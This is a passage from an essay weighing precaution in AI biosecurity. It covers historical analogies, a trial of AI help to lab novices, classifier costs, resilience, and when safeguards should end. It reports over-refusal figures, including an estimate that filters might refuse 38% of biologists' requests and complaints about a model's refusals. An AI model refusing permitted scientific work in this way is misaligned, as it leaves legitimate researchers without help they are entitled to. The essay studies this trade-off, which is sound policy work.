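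Another reasonable choice was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, as one adviser suggested. The committee never properly discussed this, although some members privately thought distribution would take too long. Storage would have spared people the side effects while keeping much of the protection. An AI company has a similar choice when it builds safeguards before it knows whether a model needs them. Distribution is easier for the company, because it can switch on a filter for every customer at once.

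### Asilomar: strict first, then looser

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. Nobody could say how likely that was. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment for each experiment matched its possible hazard. A few experiments had to wait, and many others also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

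The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in 1976, with four levels of physical containment. Researchers then tested some of the feared scenarios. In one set of experiments, they put a mouse virus's DNA into bacteria and found it far less infectious in that form than as an ordinary virus. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than normal laboratory practice. Despite the delay, human insulin from modified bacteria won American approval in 1982.

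No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, but that doesn't prove the rules prevented one, because the hazard seems to have been smaller than the scientists feared. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter that called for a pause on some of the experiments. The better lesson from Asilomar is that a field can begin with strict rules and loosen them within a few years, provided somebody does the experiments that could justify it.

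This was easier in 1975 because the field was small, few researchers had products to sell, and most of the American researchers depended on one funder, which could make following its rules a condition of funding. The hazard also stayed the same. Laboratories were still using the same weakened bacteria years later, so reassuring results from earlier experiments still applied.

Many developers in several countries build frontier AI with private money, and their models change every few months, so a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about the next. The Asilomar meeting also left biological weapons off its agenda, whereas the weapon entry is entirely about deliberate misuse. A single company is more like the biologists of 1975, because its managers control the budget and can impose rules on everyone who trains its models.

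A more recent warning came even earlier in a technology's development. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural organisms. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with almost no immune resistance. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror-image life. The group thought such a bacterium was at least a decade away, and asked funders not to support making one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

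Complying with the request meant giving up little, because nobody had made a mirror bacterium. The group also excluded research on individual mirror-image molecules from the request, since these might make useful drugs. The AI team has a harder choice, because its customers want the biology skills that create the hazard. It is also too early to call the warning a success, and success will be difficult to prove, because if nobody ever makes the bacteria, nobody will find out how dangerous they would have been.

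### A trial of AI help in a real laboratory

For AI, the closest equivalent to the NIH-era experiments is a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which used a harmless virus and together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

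The models included Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with its stronger safeguards, and the trial ran without safety classifiers. It therefore tested roughly the kind of help those classifiers were meant to block.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate at growing cells was 69%, compared with 55% for the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had more completions at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

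The main result supports only limited conclusions. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a 90% chance would require roughly 450 people in each group. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so the trial leaves out some of the obstacles a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and the trial did not test whether they help experts.

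Still, the trial suggests that AI gave novices only modest help, so the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI added in 2025 probably prevented less harm by novices than the companies had feared. That doesn't make adding them a mistake, because both companies decided before the trial ended, when models were scoring high on biology tests and forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. The safeguards were also in place by 2026, when Anthropic was treating its strongest models as past the lower weapons threshold.

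### What precaution costs AI developers

Computing costs are the easiest to measure. O'Brien and colleagues' data filter used less than 1% of training compute, and OpenAI's monitoring added about 20% to running costs.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that its filters would refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and add 23.7% to computing costs. About a year later, the company reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version. These averages can hide a heavy burden on one group. If biologists send 1% of all requests and receive all the extra refusals, an overall rate of 0.38% means the filters refuse an extra 38% of biologists' requests. Such a concentration would fit the complaints about Claude Fable 5 better than the average does. Developers should publish refusal rates by field, or at least measure them.

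Nobody seems to have measured the benefits lost when a company delays a model. The loss depends on what the delay holds up. If a drug company can't find a molecule without the model, releasing the model three months later delays the drug by three months, even if five years of clinical trials follow.

The claim that precaution gives less careful rivals an advantage also rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead and pauses for six. The world gains three months without the dangerous ability, and then a less careful company has it first. This is a serious objection to long pauses by one company, but a weak one to data filtering, which hardly slows development. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are harder to see. Developers are therefore likely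 to overrate the costs of prevention.

### Is resilience a better investment?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would put more of the effort outside the AI companies. They consider AI transformative but expect how fast people and organisations change to limit its effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They want a broad range of defences, of which aligning the models is only one, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by detecting outbreaks early or keeping power stations running during a cyberattack.

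Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The commitment alone does not provide a working defence, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

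If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change, precaution holds back the benefits of AI less than it appears to. Hospitals and firms that need years to adopt a new model lose little when it arrives three months late. Attackers face practical obstacles too, as the novices in the laboratory did, but it might take only one group overcoming them to cause a catastrophe, whereas the benefits depend on thousands of organisations adopting the model successfully.

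Resilience and early precaution compete partly because each makes the other less valuable. If a hazard has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths and each defence would halve it, the first defence saves 500 lives and the second saves only 250. Each can also weaken the other. Strict limits on AI models' biology skills may slow the vaccine research that resilience depends on, and a government that trusts its defences may allow riskier models.

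The strongest reason to want both precaution and resilience is that resilience takes longer to build. A team can filter its training data in days, whereas a country needs years to add hospital capacity. Precaution by the leading developers gives everyone else some of that time. Resilience also helps protect against models from developers who took no precautions, and against attacks that nobody foresaw. It is a better substitute for precaution where people can recover, as from most power cuts, than where the first failure could kill millions. If the invented team relied on resilience for the weapon entry, it would be depending on work that other people may not have done.

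### When should a precaution end?

A precaution can outlast the evidence for it. In 1968, American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after studies found harmful effects in animals that ate irradiated food. They approved no new uses until 1983, two years after a World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe. The US agriculture department estimated that irradiating 10% of poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner conclude that regulators should plan from the start to re-evaluate their decisions.

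The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle similarly states that measures should be proportionate, be open to review as new data arrive, and specify who must produce the evidence. It also states that authorities should keep a measure while the evidence is incomplete and the risk is still too high for society to accept. *Guidance on the application of the precautionary principle in the EU* (Oldervoll, Asenova and colleagues, 2022) describes precaution as both a safeguard, which justifies early action, and a compass, which guides research towards better options. Its procedure continues with monitoring after officials have chosen a measure. It also emphasises that the principle offers no ready-made solutions, so a team has to write its own conditions for lifting a measure.

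One of those conditions is what happens if nobody carries out the review. When France banned asbestos in 1997, it made the ban permanent but allowed temporary exemptions for white asbestos where no effective and safer substitute existed. It reviewed the exemptions every year, and users had to keep justifying them. A permanent ban with temporary exemptions is the right default for irreversible harm. A filter on a hosted model mainly burdens honest researchers, and the company can restore it within hours, so it may be better to let the filter lapse unless someone justifies keeping it.

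The team could record its conditions like this:

| Precaution | Time of review | Evidence for relaxing it | If nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad biology filter on the hosted model | Every three months | A narrower filter blocks the same dangerous requests in tests | The company switches to the narrowest filter that has passed its tests |
| Exclusion of dangerous documents | Before each pretraining run | Large enough trials show that the documents add little help | The documents stay out |
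| No publication of the weights | Before any proposed publication | Outside testers can't restore dangerous skills with further training | The weights stay private |

The evidence has to apply to the model the team plans to train, so a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would count towards relaxing the second precaution only if its participants used a model at least as capable.
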